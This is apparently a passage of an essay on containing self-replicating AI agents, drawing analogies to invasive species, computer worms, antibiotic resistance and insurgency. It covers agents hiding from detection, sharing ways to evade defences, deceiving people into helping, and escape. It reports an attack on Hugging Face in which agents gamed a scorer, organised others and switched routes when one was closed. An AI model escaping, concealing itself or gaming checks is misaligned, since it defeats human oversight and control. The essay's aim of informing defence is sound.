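**Design and inheritance.** Weeds evolve herbicide tolerance through chance mutations that their offspring inherit. If one plant in a million has a mutation that lets it leave twice as many offspring as the others, its descendants need about 20 generations to become half of the population. An agent can develop a useful trick on purpose and write it down, and every agent that reads the note can use it at once.

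Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways for a population to adapt after its environment changes. In their model, each individual takes one of two actions, and only one of the actions succeeds in each generation. A population grows fastest over time if it takes each action as often as that action succeeds. If the first action succeeds with probability *p* and individuals choose it with probability *f*, the growth they lose per generation is

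*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

For example, if an action succeeds 70% of the time but individuals choose it only half the time, the loss is 0.08, which means about 8% less growth per generation. With natural selection alone, the loss shrinks only as lineages with better habits become common, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. The loss shrinks faster if individuals learn and pass on what they learn. It shrinks fastest if they also create several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, provided they learn well enough.

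Agents that adapt faster don't always adapt towards the right goal. If they test their variants against the wrong measure, more testing leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. A developer could therefore see a lineage improve on every test while it drifted away from what the developer wanted. The same mistake might slow the growth of a population that had already escaped, because that growth depends on how well its variants work in practice, not on their test scores.

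Agents can also acquire abilities from unrelated lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from other kinds of bacteria. TechRadar suggests that if one AI learned to escape, every other AI could immediately learn how. This could happen only among agents that can exchange messages or files, so keeping agents apart still helps limit the spread.

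**Planning and concealment.** When ecologists estimate how likely they are to miss a species, they assume it doesn't know they are looking. If each search has a 90% chance of finding a population, and searches are independent, three searches will all miss it only 0.1% of the time. If an agent recognises the method and hides from it, three searches may be hardly better than one, and all three could still miss it 10% of the time. Seeds in the soil cause a similar problem, but they can't learn from the search. Using different methods is therefore more useful against agents than repeating the same one.

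**Speed and distance.** Many species spread outward along an edge, where managers can set traps or inspect vehicles. If a weed starts at one point and its edge advances 10 kilometres a year, the area it occupies grows fourfold between the tenth year and the twentieth. A population that doubles every year would grow about a thousandfold in the same decade. Real invasions also jump when people carry weeds long distances, but agents have no edge at all. Networks do have checkpoints, such as cloud accounts and identity checks, which can stop agents abruptly, but only those that have to pass through them.

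### What makes agents easier to manage

Unlike a weed, which grows on free sunlight, an AI agent needs chips that somebody owns, and data centres charge for every hour of use. A growing population of agents would soon need a large income or a lot of stolen computing power.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival, because AI and people share them. Metering makes this less likely to go unnoticed, since data centre owners would detect the lost capacity long before it threatened anyone's survival. This protection is much weaker on household devices and will weaken further as small models improve.

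A software company can remotely send a fix to millions of computers within days, whereas no biologist can make every native predator in Australia immune to cane toad poison. Defenders against AI agents therefore have a large advantage, because they can change the environment faster than they could search it for agents. But fixes only work on machines that somebody maintains, and the Mozi worm has lasted for years on unmaintained ones. An agent that took over the updating system could also use it to spread.

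### Differences that could help either side

**Identical copies.** Evolution needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses have no source of variation, and that it is unclear where variation in AI would mainly come from. Copying errors are an unlikely source, since computers can check that a file was copied correctly. Changes would come instead from developers, users and self-editing agents.

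Until that happens, every copy has the same flaws, so one fix may stop them all. Selection doesn't necessarily remove this weakness. In eight of the ten runs in which Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder, and every agent in the experiment used the same model. But copies also share strengths, so if one can break into a particular kind of server, the rest probably can too. Agents that can switch models are even harder to stop, because a flaw in one model may not exist in the next.

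Invasive species and AI agents can both have human allies. In Italy, for example, legal action by animal-rights groups halted the eradication of grey squirrels. But agents can also ask for help, pay for it or deceive people into giving it. On balance this makes them harder to manage, although a court can identify an agent's owner, and a company that profits from an agent may be easier to regulate than thousands of snake owners.

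**Defenders can use AI.** Boudry expects docile AI to hunt down feral AI. This resembles biological control, except that defenders can keep their agents on their own machines instead of releasing them. AI could also search logs far faster than people can. That probably makes agents easier to manage than invasive species, as long as defenders have the better models.

The defending agents would also have to remain loyal. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates 100 agents that grow hops and barley, trade them to make beer, and divide the beer between people and their own expansion. Agents that give people less can take over more farms, so selfish principles spread. Agents that refused to trade with selfish partners slowed the decline in generosity. Those that were also told to relax their rules when generosity was low gave people the most beer, about 25% more than the next best group,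 but generosity still declined over time. The agents could also read one another's principles before trading, which real defenders may be unable to do. Defenders that compete for resources and rewrite their own instructions could therefore become less loyal too.

### Worms, bacteria and insurgents

Other comparisons fit some of these differences better. Boudry considers computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AI, and notes that decades of conflict between malware and defenders have produced no truly catastrophic outcome. Chassang proposes antibiotic resistance and insurgency. They lead to different expectations about what happens when defenders remove most of a population but not all.

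| Comparison | Fits agents that | Likely result of an incomplete clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive species | Reproduce after somebody chose to release them | The survivors multiply again, and the old methods usually still work |
| Computer worms | Spread through known flaws without changing | A remnant persists on neglected machines |
| Antibiotic resistance | Vary and share useful tricks | The survivors are harder to remove by the same method |
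| Insurgency | Plan, hide and recruit | The survivors change tactics, and defenders need informants to find them |

The comparison with resistance matters most for containment. Suppose 100 agents in a population of 10,000 can evade a defence that removes 90% of the rest in each round, and none reproduce in the meantime. After three rounds only about 110 agents remain, but 91% of them can evade the defence. Reducing the population by about 99% is a real gain, but if the survivors then multiply, the same defence will remove few of them. Weeds can evolve resistance too, but agents can also pass it to unrelated agents, which weeds can't do.

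Chassang therefore warns laboratories that weak safeguards let agents practise getting around them, and that these skills can spread to other agents through files and messages. He suggests keeping some models in reserve for monitoring and intervention, as doctors do with certain antibiotics, so that other agents can't adapt to them in advance.

The attack on Hugging Face had features of both resistance and insurgency. Ideas spread among the agents without any agent copying itself. One agent passed its notes, including a mistaken theory of how the scorer worked, to a new agent with the same task. The new agent accepted the theory and began organising hundreds of others. When OpenAI closed the route the agents had been using, the agents found another.

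At least one agent read the message board, judged the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to join. Counterinsurgency depends heavily on whether civilians report what they see, and Chassang proposes training agents to report attacks as well as refuse to join them. Weeds and computer worms can do neither. An agent that runs from fixed instructions and keeps no memory is probably best compared to a worm, but the comparisons with invasive species and insurgency become more useful as agents learn and communicate.

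### What the word "invasive" leaves out

Some ecologists object that "invasive" mixes the fact that a species spreads with the judgement that its spread is bad. In 2011 Mark Davis and 18 other ecologists argued in *Nature* that conservationists should judge species by their effects rather than their origins. They pointed to tamarisk, a shrub that Americans had spent decades destroying even though an endangered bird nests in it. In reply, 141 scientists wrote that most conservation biologists don't oppose introduced species as such, and that serious harm may take decades to appear.

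Most introduced species do no significant harm, so it would usually be wrong to treat a new one as a threat. Researchers also have more reason to study a species that ruins crops than one that feeds bees, and a database of damage leaves out benefits. But some species that look harmless now will cause harm after a lag phase.

The objection about origins doesn't carry over to agents, because they have no native range, but the objection about values does. "Rogue" and "feral" also combine a description with a judgment. An agent that starts extra copies when a shop is busy and deletes them afterwards is propagating, and its owner may be happy with it. People can also disagree about the same agent, as a farmer and a park ranger may disagree about a pasture grass. A list of incidents would leave out the useful agents, just as a list of pests leaves out most introduced plants.

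### Which lessons survive

| Lesson from species | What supports it for agents | What weakens it for agents | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a harm is rare, most candidates that fail a test are harmless | The arithmetic applies to any test | Concealment makes the error rates uncertain | Yes |
| A fixed share of introductions become pests | Nothing | Agents change by design and share flaws | No |
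| Behaviour elsewhere is the best guide | Identical copies tend to behave alike in similar conditions | New tools, inherited notes and concealment | Only for an unchanged agent in similar conditions |
| Small releases often die out | Each copy needs costly hardware | Agents need no mate and can share skills | Only if agents do worse in small numbers |
| A quiet period doesn't prove that a release is harmless | Agents can hide, and better models appear | Fast growth shows up sooner | Yes, over months rather than decades |
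| Removal is cheapest early | Agents multiply quickly and may learn to evade defences | Remote updates can make later removal cheaper | Yes, and more strongly |
| Containment can pay when eradication fails | Owners meter hardware and can update it remotely | Agents have no edge to patrol and may learn to evade controls | Probably in data centres, doubtful on household devices |
| Conditions work best before release | A company can keep a hosted agent's model on its own machines | Users can remove controls from a downloaded agent | Yes for hosted agents, barely for downloadable ones |
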